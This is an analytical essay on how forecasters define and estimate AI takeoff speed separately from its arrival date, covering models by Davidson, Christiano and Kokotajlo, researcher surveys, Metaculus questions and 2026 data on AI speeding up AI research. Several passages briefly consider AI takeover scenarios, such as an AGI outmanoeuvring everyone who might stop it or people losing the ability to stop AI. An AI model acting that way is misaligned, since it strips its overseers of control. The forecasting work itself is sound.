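In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined takeoff as the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier starting point. He uses the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks.

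Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. At 5%, a single success such as automated driving might be enough to begin the interval, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the world. About half of world GDP of roughly $100 trillion goes to labour, so automating 20% of that work would be worth around $10 trillion a year. He chose this interval because he thinks the main disagreement is about how long AI will have enormous effects while still below human level. He treats the time from AGI to superintelligence separately, and guesses it will be less than a year.

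The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from the automated coder to superintelligence, so the period it measures can begin while AI still can't do most jobs outside software engineering.

Paul Christiano uses world output instead of a list of abilities to define takeoff speed. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown at about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years.

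Suppose AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2027 and 100% at the start of 2031. A company has an automated coder at the start of 2029, and superintelligence arrives at the start of 2032.

| Definition | Clock starts | Clock stops | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI, 2031 | Superintelligence, 2032 | 1 year |
| Davidson | 20% of tasks, 2027 | 100% of tasks, 2031 | 4 years |
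| AI Futures Project | Automated coder, 2029 | Superintelligence, 2032 | 3 years |
| Christiano | Not a length of time | Not a length of time | Slow or fast, depending on output |

Bostrom's definition of takeoff starts at the point where Davidson's ends. If one person expects takeoff to last one year and another expects four, they may be using different definitions and expect the same future.

These dates don't determine whether takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. Suppose world output first doubles within a single year in 2032. If it grew by 6%, 10%, 15% and 30% in the four years before that, it rose by only 74% in total, so takeoff was fast. Takeoff was slow if the growth rates were instead 10%, 15%, 25% and 40%, because output then more than doubled over the four years. AI could have the same abilities in both cases, with firms using it sooner in the second.

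"Slow" also means different things to different people. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow might last only a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. A gradual takeoff can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still steep.

Christiano wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world *sooner*. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky called this misleading, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from today. The disagreement is about which date to hold fixed. If two forecasters both expect superintelligence in 2040, the one who expects a slower takeoff must expect weaker AI to transform the economy earlier. If they instead both expect human-level AI in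 2033, that forecaster must expect superintelligence later than the other does.

### Agreeing on the date but not the speed

Three invented forecasters show why one number is not enough.

| Forecaster | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Ben | 2030 | 2045 | 15 years |
| Chloe | 2045 | 2046 | 1 year |

If a survey asked only for the date of human-level AI, Ana and Ben would agree. If it asked only about takeoff speed, Ana and Chloe would agree. If it asked only for the date of superintelligence, Ben and Chloe would give answers a year apart, even though they disagree about both the date of human-level AI and takeoff speed.

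A government would need to prepare differently for each of their forecasts. Suppose it starts work in 2027, needs five years to set up a competent AI regulator, and the regulator then needs 18 months to learn from each serious accident and change its rules. If Ana is right, the regulator opens a year after superintelligence arrives. If Ben is right, it still opens after human-level AI arrives, but it has 13 years before superintelligence, enough to correct its rules eight times. If Chloe is right, it opens 13 years before human-level AI arrives, but after that it won't have time to correct its rules even once before superintelligence. The government therefore needs to know the date to decide when to be ready, and the speed to decide how much it can leave until it has seen what goes wrong.

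Some people want to influence the date and the speed of takeoff separately. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case that developers should reach AGI early but without sudden jumps. Its authors found the case stronger than they had expected, and thought that if it was wrong, convincing people at OpenAI of that might be very important. Because the proposal combines an early date with a slow takeoff, it doesn't fit on a single scale running from "soon and fast" to "late and slow".

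The evidence for the two questions also differs. METR's time horizon compares AI with people, so it can help to forecast when AI will match them. It can't measure the rest of a takeoff in the same way, because nobody can time how long people take over tasks that no person can do. The speed depends on matters such as how useful extra AI researchers are without extra chips, and how fast companies can build factories. (The effect of AI on AI research matters to both questions.)

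Without direct evidence about takeoff speed, people often argue from analogy. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of our effect on the environment, so a small improvement in design might produce a huge jump in ability. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make AI useful at every stage. His reply weakens the analogy, though Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't prove AI's usefulness will grow smoothly. Either of them could be right about takeoff speed whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or in 2045.

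Ajeya Cotra thinks much of the disagreement about AI risk now comes from differing views on takeoff speed. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she recalls that a decade earlier people often argued about whether AGI was over a century away or might be only 20 years away. Now even people who are relatively unworried about extinction often expect AGI within ten years. She suspects many of them also expect AGI to take a very long time to transform the physical world.

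She fixes the date to compare their views. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. How many years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years, would those fields then make in each calendar year?

- People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would improve its own software until it was unimaginably superhuman, within months. Physical technology would hardly change during that time, but the resulting AI would then need only days, weeks or months to make centuries of progress.
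- People who expect a slow takeoff think AI must also automate the physical work of producing more AI, such as making chips. Progress would accelerate more gradually, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years.
- Many sceptics think research would go modestly faster, or that AI would merely prevent a slowdown.

Takeoff speed determines how much a lead in AI matters. If a country six months ahead in AI gained weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's, it could probably impose its will on them. If research sped up only modestly, a six-month lead would matter much less. Slowing down is also more valuable if takeoff is fast. Cotra imagines a slowdown giving people a year or two to adjust to the technology of 2100 before they have to deal with that of 2200.

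She offers no survey of the sceptics, and some of the agreement on dates may be only verbal. She notes that people with the very shortest timelines often mean a milder version of AGI, which lengthens the interval between AGI and superintelligence. Someone who calls the best system of 2027 AGI and expects superintelligence in 2032 is forecasting a five-year takeoff. Someone who expects the same systems but reserves the term for one that arrives in 2031 is forecasting a one-year takeoff.

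### Survey and Metaculus questions about the interval

AI Impacts has asked researchers about both the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the speed of takeoff since 2016. Its questions on speed begin "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point", so someone who expects HLMI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2130 can give the same answer. One group of respondents estimates the chance that machine intelligence will then dramatically increase the rate of technological progress, for example by a factor of ten. Another group estimates the chance of AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions. The table compares the median answers, from Grace and colleagues, with the forecast dates for HLMI.

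| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Date by which HLMI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

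Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but none of the median answers about the speed of progress after HLMI changed. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 20% while many respondents become slightly more or less confident. Between about 210 and 370 people answered each question. Even so, whatever led researchers to expect HLMI sooner had no visible effect on how fast they expected progress to be after it.

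The answers point to a slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense. A straight line between 10% at two years and 60% at 30 years reaches 50% after about 24 years. The true interval may be longer, because the wording given by AI Impacts counts AI as vastly better if it is "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine no more capable than a human expert could qualify if it cost almost nothing.

A third group judged an argument for an intelligence explosion: once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. In 2023, 29% of the group thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. So the typical researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion but was far from ruling one out.

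Metaculus also has a question about the interval between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021). In late October 2025, the median forecast from 332 forecasters was 32.6 months.

That is under three years, compared with roughly 24 for the AI researchers. The Metaculus interval also starts from a much easier milestone than HLMI, so it should be longer. Differences in how the questions describe superintelligence could explain part of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the two groups really disagree about speed.

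Metaculus forecasters also disagree with each other. In November 2024 the median answer to casens's question was 42.2 months, but the middle half of the forecast ran from 12 months to almost 12 years. The forecast also gave about an 11% chance of more than 50 years. Over the following year the median fell by almost ten months, while the forecast date for weakly general AI moved by only five days, from 2 October to 27 September 2027.

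That fall may not mean much, because another 49 people joined the question during the year and they may have expected a shorter interval. The median rose on a related question, Matthew Barnett's *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, which is about a superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions. It was 19.7 months in December 2024 and 22.4 months in October 2025.

To get a proper date for superintelligence, Metaculus would need to ask the same people for it directly, rather than add the median interval to the median date. That sum, September 2027 plus 32.6 months, gives June 2030. But the possible intervals stretch much further above their median than below it, and adding such a skewed interval to a date normally gives a median later than the sum of the two medians. Far more people had also forecast the date (about 1,700) than the interval, so the sum might not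 describe anyone's actual opinion.

### Diffusion, the delay between ability and use

When people will use the AI depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through workplaces and daily life, which neither a date nor a takeoff speed measures. Scott Alexander forecasts diffusion separately in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. The "diffusion gap" is the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of those jobs.

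The table shows how soon after AGI he expects each development.

| Development after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No estimate |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own laboratories and factories could make a century of progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
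| People could no longer stop AI from eliminating humanity if it wanted to | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

He gives no 75% figure for diffusion because he thinks other changes would have made the idea obsolete by then.

If each milestone happens at his median date, AGI arrives in 2034 and AI surpasses the top geniuses in 2038, but it doesn't do half of knowledge work until 2044. Judging AI's progress by the jobs it had taken would therefore underestimate it by years.

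Alexander starts with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves this to ten years because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage. He admits that he also chose ten years to avoid objections from economists. The gap could be shorter because AGI could do much of the work of introducing itself, including the work of the IT staff and security experts a company would otherwise have to hire. Regulation could make the gap longer, and it accounts for nearly all of the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years. He notes, though, that regulation has delayed the robotaxi company Waymo by only about five years.

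His argument for a shorter gap is strongest for companies that already want to use AI. An AI that can install itself doesn't help a hospital that isn't allowed to use it. If regulators caused most of the delay, better AI would shorten it only by persuading them or by being shown to work in jobs that need no approval.

Keeping diffusion separate also distinguishes two kinds of sceptic. One expects AGI in 2030 but thinks AI will improve little after that. The other expects superintelligence in 2031 but thinks laws and habits will keep it out of most industries until the 2040s. Their forecasts for the 2030s could look similar on Cotra's Planned Obsolescence yardstick, because both expect batteries and spacecraft to improve at close to the usual rate. Only the second has reason to worry in 2031 that someone will steal the superintelligence or that its developer will lose control of it.

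### Kokotajlo's objection to GDP

GDP is easy to measure and covers the whole economy, so several people have used it to define both when AI arrives and how fast it takes off. Christiano used it to define takeoff, and the strict definition of transformative AI is software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that GDP growth is a poor guide to either question.

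What matters most for AI risk, in his view, is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. Growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI, but they might need different abilities and take different lengths of time to follow. He suggests several ways in which the point of no return could come first:

- AI might learn the skills needed for politics or war before those needed to run an economy.
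- An AI that costs $1 million a day to run could advise a political faction but would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers.
- Building factories and competing with established firms could take years, while a seizure of power might take less.
- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it.

If he is right, it is also a mistake to argue that AGI must be at least five years away because AI would otherwise have raised growth already.

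Two of his scenarios show how growth could be a misleading measure of takeoff speed. In one, AI improves over several years, with many profitable products and public alarm, but the products spread so slowly that annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. That takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test. In the other, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and suddenly produces an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon outmanoeuvres everyone who might stop it, but it is too expensive to transform the economy at once, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The same test would classify this takeoff as slow.

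Davidson rejected a GDP-based definition for a similar reason. He considered measuring how long annual GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%, but AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks held back the economy. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. His example is vaccines, which scientists can already design in a day, so faster design would do little to speed up their arrival. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* suggests that governments might keep even very capable AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine, in which case it would not make everybody rich.

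Kokotajlo also gave a historical example: by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet on his graph world output was still following its ancient trend. A commenter on his essay disputed this with population figures, which are a rough guide to output before industrialisation. The UK's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported his case less than he had thought, and agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth would probably accelerate there first.

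Barnett supported Kokotajlo with a different historical argument. Economists have found that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly reorganisation, and that such technologies can lower output at first. According to Kokotajlo's later review of his own essay, Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because companies would develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier technologies. They could then put each generation to use in the months or years before a much better one arrived.

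The disagreement depends partly on how fast AI's share of the economy grows. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve slowly but have no major effect on GDP until just before it transformed the economy. A reply to the post, apparently Christiano's own, uses a simple model in which AI can fully replace people:

world output = human output + AI output

Suppose human output grows by 3% a year and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces about as much as people do. By then, world output has grown about 2.2-fold over the previous four years, so takeoff is slow. If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces only a third as much as people. World output has then grown by only about half over the previous four years, so takeoff is fast.

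The reply's writer thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, and had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. Most of that probability was for cases close to the boundary. He expected growth to be more gradual than in the model, because people and AI can produce more together than separately, and because chips and other equipment can't multiply as quickly as software. He also thought it fairly likely that takeoff would be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on the value assigned to AI research. Even people who accept Christiano's definition could therefore disagree afterward about whether takeoff had been fast.

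Kokotajlo would instead judge how slow a takeoff is by conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- whether smaller failures give warning of catastrophic ones
- how much the leading AI systems differ from one another
- how worried people are about the risks
- whether many projects share the lead
- how much new technology has already changed the world

These are closer than a growth rate to what a government would want to know, but they are much harder to turn into a forecasting question. They could also conflict, since a takeoff might give plenty of warning while a single company held the lead, and Kokotajlo offers no way to combine the answers into a speed. A commenter named Ofer proposed adding foreseeability, a condition that would fail if someone created AI with a transformative ability while most influential people thought such AI very unlikely to appear within a year.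 That condition is easier to test if someone asks those people for their forecasts beforehand.

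## Where date and speed depend on each other

The date of human-level AI and the speed of takeoff both depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI helps researchers before it reaches human level, it gets there sooner. The same help, probably stronger by then, sets the pace of progress afterwards.

Suppose human-level AI is four years of progress away at today's pace, and that halfway there AI becomes good enough to double the speed of research. The first half takes two years and the second takes one, so human-level AI arrives after three years instead of four. If superintelligence needs another four years of progress at today's pace, and research stays at double speed, it arrives two years after that. The table repeats the calculation for other speed-ups.

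| Speed-up from the halfway point | Wait for human-level AI | Further wait for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 4 years |
| 2-fold | 3 years | 2 years |
| 10-fold | 2.2 years | 5 months |
| 100-fold | 2 years | 2 weeks |

In this example, human-level AI is at least two years away however large the speed-up, because researchers have to do the first half of the work at the old pace. The time from human-level AI to superintelligence has no such minimum. Two forecasters who expect a tenfold and a hundredfold speed-up would give dates for human-level AI about two months apart, but the first would expect a takeoff ten times as long.

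When AI starts helping with research also matters. If AI doubled the speed of research only for the last quarter of the work, human-level AI would arrive just six months early, and takeoff would still last two years.

### Davidson's model of the feedback

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy turned this feedback into a model. It starts from almost the same training requirements as Cotra's biological anchors, but lets AI help to develop its successors. Each step of the simulation works as follows:

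1. The effective compute of the largest training run is software efficiency × computation per dollar × spending.
2. That figure determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. Davidson's best guess is that AGI would need 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to perform 20% of tasks would need 10³². He calls the difference, here 10,000-fold, the effective FLOP gap.
3. Automation increases the amount of research. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. With unlimited AI workers output could rise eightfold, but the tasks left to people prevent it from rising further.
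4. Research improves software and chips. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brings about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. For chips, it brings about five doublings of computation per dollar.
5. Investors respond. Once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, research budgets grow faster, and developers triple the share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run each year until they reach a cap.

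The larger training run produces AI that can automate more tasks, and the cycle repeats. Davidson built in stages his estimate of takeoff, the time it takes AI to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to 100%.

| Version | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Rough calculation without AI's help | 8 years |
| Full model without AI's help | 12 years |
| Full model with AI's help | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 3 years |

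AI's help shortens takeoff by about seven years in the best-guess case. Davidson estimates that this help also brings AGI about six years earlier than Cotra's method does. When he varied the inputs, his median date was 2043, compared with 2053 for hers.

He then repeated the 10,000 runs with a much lower training requirement.

| Median requirement | 20% chance of AGI by | Median date | Median takeoff | 80% interval for takeoff |
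|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP | Late 2032 | Early 2043 | 2.9 years | 0.8 to 12.5 years |
| 10³¹ FLOP | Mid-2028 | Late 2033 | 1.7 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |

If AGI is easier to build, it arrives earlier and takeoff is faster. Takeoff is faster partly because the effective FLOP gap can't be larger than the distance from today's largest training run to AGI. Also, if AGI is close, developers will still be using a small share of the world's chips for their largest run when takeoff begins, and they can multiply that share quickly. Takeoff can last decades only if AGI is very hard to build, because AI that already earns trillions of dollars a year would attract enough investment to cover a moderate distance within about ten years.

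In Davidson's model, the training requirement influenced takeoff speed most, followed by the size of the gap, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. Most measurements in particular fields showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but Davidson cautiously assumed two and a half. Faster doubling would have brought AGI forward by two to five years and also shortened takeoff.

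Davidson did not fully trust the simulation, because it leaves out training data and the delays in putting AI to work, and it assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over move at once to the remaining tasks. His own median for takeoff was still three years, but he gave a 10% chance that it would last less than about four months and another 10% chance that it would last more than 20 years. He also noted that a developer might make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI work for longer on each task. Allowing for this moved his best-guess date about five years earlier, to around 2040.

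Other people can enter their own numbers into the model. In 2023 Kokotajlo tried a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a gap of only 100-fold and twice the returns to software research. The model then projected that AI would automate 32% of AI research tasks in 2026 and that runaway growth would occur in mid-2028. The same equations had given 2043 under a different assumption about one quantity that nobody can measure.

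### Early coders and fast takeoffs

The AI Futures Model also connects an early date with a fast takeoff. Once AI has taken over the research, the pace depends largely on whether each doubling of its contribution takes less time than the last. The forecasters estimate this from improvements in research taste alone, leaving out extra chips. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, so better taste would not have been enough for runaway growth. But the doublings got faster in 38% of the runs, and in 17% of the runs each took less than about 70% as long as the last.

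In the runs where a superhuman coder arrived in 2027, the chance of a very aggressive takeoff roughly doubled, to 35%.

The model's connection between date and speed is partly a result and partly an assumption. Some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after the coding milestone, so they move the date and the speed together. The forecasters also assumed that AI which improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at research taste. Anyone who doubts that assumption has reason to expect a weaker connection than the model gives.

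Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the relation ran in this direction. If AGI takes longer, companies will have accumulated far more computing power by the time they find a method that works. The first successful method will probably also waste a lot of it, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. By that argument, a late AGI could have the fastest takeoff. He said he trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates.

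### When a slower takeoff comes earlier

In Davidson's model, however, if the training requirement for AGI stays fixed, a wider gap between that requirement and the one for the first really useful AI makes takeoff slower but AGI earlier. This is because the useful AI arrives sooner and has longer to help develop AGI.

Suppose AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP of effective compute and the largest training run uses 10³⁰. Each tenfold increase takes two years without AI's help and one year with it, and the help begins when AI can do 20% of tasks.

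| AI can do 20% of tasks at | Wait for that | Takeoff | Total wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 8 years | 2 years | 10 years |
| 10³² FLOP | 4 years | 4 years | 8 years |

The second takeoff is twice as long as the first but ends two years earlier. Davidson found something similar in the full model, where shortening takeoff by two years in this way delayed AGI by about three. The same mechanism underlies Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means larger effects sooner. In the second row, AI begins to transform the economy four years earlier than in the first.

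The two relations are compatible. Among forecasters who disagree about how hard AGI is, those who predict earlier dates will tend to predict faster takeoffs. Among forecasters who agree about that but disagree about how useful weaker AI will be, those who predict earlier dates will tend to predict slower takeoffs. A survey whose respondents disagreed in both ways might find almost no correlation between date and speed, even if every respondent thought the two were closely connected.

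Christiano has since become much more worried about the near future. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff, and reports that in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In lectures published that November in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he expected AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it began to automate AI research. That forecast is compatible with gradual progress. Even if AI's help grows steadily, it may multiply research speed by ten soon after doubling it.

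### Progress before the last condition

The definition of human-level AI also links the two forecasts. Muehlhauser pointed out in 2016 that AI won't reach human level in every occupation at once. By the time it meets the last condition in a definition such as his, it will probably be vastly above human level on many or most of the others, so its abilities may seem to "woosh" past the milestone. The exception is if the skills most useful for improving AI are the last to reach human level, though he thought a fast takeoff was possible even then.

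Suppose AI matches the best AI researchers in 2030, matches typical workers in 95% of occupations in 2034, becomes superintelligent in 2035, and can do the last remaining physical job in 2042. Takeoff from "human-level" AI to superintelligence then lasts five years if "human-level" means the first milestone, one year if it means the second, and minus seven years if it means the last. The last figure is negative because superintelligence concerns cognitive tasks and doesn't depend on progress in robotics. A stricter definition of "human-level" makes the date later and takeoff shorter, even if the forecaster still expects the same events in the same years.

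Davidson's results suggest that much of the acceleration could come before AI can automate every cognitive task. In his median case, software efficiency doubles every 2.4 years five years before that milestone, and about every ten weeks one year before it. World output is then doubling in about eight months, though Davidson thinks this is too fast because the model ignores delays in deployment. Measuring takeoff only from full automation would miss most of this change.

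AI researchers' survey answers fit badly with Muehlhauser's argument, since they imply a wait of roughly 24 years between high-level machine intelligence and AI vastly better than people at all professions. But machines that had just learned to do the last remaining task better than people would already be far ahead at most others. Some respondents may have imagined an AI that reaches human level at every task at the same time.

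### How much AI contributes to AI research

Until 2026, forecasters had to guess how strong the feedback was. AI companies have since published figures, and one outside organisation has examined a company's internal data.

*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI's share of the code the company approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Neither figure measures speed, because a company could automate most of its coding and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish.

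Davidson's formula gives a rough idea of how much faster research might go at 26%. If AI automates a share x of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x) and, on his best guess about bottlenecks, at most the cube of that. For 26%, the range is 1.35 to 2.5. The comparison is loose because Anthropic counted work that AI had done, while Davidson's x is the value-weighted share of tasks that AI could do. Still, it suggests that AI can lead a quarter of a company's research without multiplying the overall speed of that research by more than two or three.

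METR tried to measure the speed itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which prompted the AI Futures Project's November revision. It compared Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The company's benchmark index showed a 1.9-fold speed-up, for which Infobae gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range is wider, at 1.3 to 3.

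Within that range, four years of progress at the old pace would take just over three years at 1.3 times the speed, two years at twice the speed and 16 months at three times. Uncertainty about how fast Anthropic is moving now can therefore shift a forecast date by about 21 months, even if the pace rises no further. Lifland's forecast also depends on the speed of progress. Mowshowitz quotes him as moving his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, chiefly because of METR's estimate.

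The acceleration was larger than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic had reported at least 1.5 in the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and then 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because METR added models that Anthropic had not yet released. The 1.7 and the 1.9 are therefore based on much the same data and are not independent results.

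The unreleased models matter a great deal because, as Mowshowitz concedes, someone could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. METR's later tests can't settle this, since Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models. METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

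Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

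According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that it makes few contributions fully autonomously, although there were signs that these would soon matter more. A twofold speed-up from assistants is direct evidence that the date will come earlier than the old trend implied. It is weaker evidence about takeoff once AI chooses the research directions, because the assistants' success depends partly on the people who direct them.

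OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. Its agents' success rate on real research tasks at the company rose between March and October, but by the rough calculation made earlier, the task length at which they were 80% reliable hardly changed. The success rates are also OpenAI's own figures, and they measure how often agents finish assigned tasks, not how fast OpenAI's models improve. So the data don't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, but they are a reason not to assume that every AI company has sped up as much.

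### Whether the feedback runs away

If research stays at twice its earlier speed, the wait for every later milestone gets shorter, but an intelligence explosion requires the speed to keep rising. More than 20 researchers considered this possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026. According to Stan, they include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity.

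In HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, the "godfathers of AI" describe an intelligence explosion as AI dramatically accelerating its own progress, compressing years of advances into months or less. They say preliminary evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is possible. They consider automated AI research the most likely cause, because AI already contributes to its own development and companies can deploy an improved system as soon as they have built it.

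The researchers connect this speed to a date, writing that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Once AI reached expert level, one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) compares that number with the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models. It also lists the obstacles that the researchers acknowledge: limited hardware, the difficulty of automating research completely, and diminishing returns.

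Those obstacles would greatly reduce the benefit of a larger workforce. In the AI Futures Model's default settings, quadrupling coding labour only doubles coding speed, so a thousandfold increase, from thousands of researchers to millions, would make coding about 32 times faster. Overall progress would speed up by less than that, because experiments would still have to share the company's chips. Even so, a tenfold speed-up would fit a year's progress into about five weeks, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out the compression that the researchers fear.

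*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* examines the economic conditions under which growth would feed on itself. It models several kinds of research that help one another, as better chips help software research. In this model, automation can offset the tendency of ideas to become harder to find, because progress in one field raises productivity in the others and because higher output funds more research. The second effect depends on customers and factories, so it may be too slow to matter in a takeoff of a few months. Over several years, it could matter a great deal and also bring the date forward.

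In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that growth that would make capability infinite at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. Such growth is possible only if the generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, quickly approaches zero.

To see why, suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, and the first takes six months to develop. The later ones can speed up in different ways:

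- If each generation takes 70% as long as the one before, all the generations together, however many there are, fit into 20 months.
- If the generations take 6 months, then 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 (six months divided by the number of the generation), growth is faster than exponential, but no date exists by which an unlimited number of generations will be complete.
- If each takes 70% as long as the last until they reach a minimum of two months, perhaps because training and testing can't go any faster, growth settles into a steady exponential. Capability then increases 64-fold a year.

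The third case would still overwhelm most institutions, so Ord's argument does not guarantee a manageable takeoff. But the minimum time per generation could affect the speed of takeoff much more than the date of human-level AI. If human-level AI is only two or three generations away, a two-month minimum hardly delays it. The minimum begins to matter afterwards, when generations would otherwise take weeks or days.

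### Forecasting the two together

If date and speed influence each other, separate forecasts of each can mislead even when both are right. The table gives an invented forecast of date and speed together, where "fast" means a takeoff that lasts less than two years.

| | Fast takeoff | Slower takeoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by 2032 | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Human-level AI later | 15% | 45% | 60% |
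| Total | 45% | 55% | 100% |

The forecaster gives a 30% chance that human-level AI arrives early and takes off fast, the case that leaves the least time to prepare. A government that saw only the totals might multiply them and get 18%. With the joint forecast, the government could also revise its plans if human-level AI arrives by 2032, because the chance of a fast takeoff would then rise from 45% to 75%.

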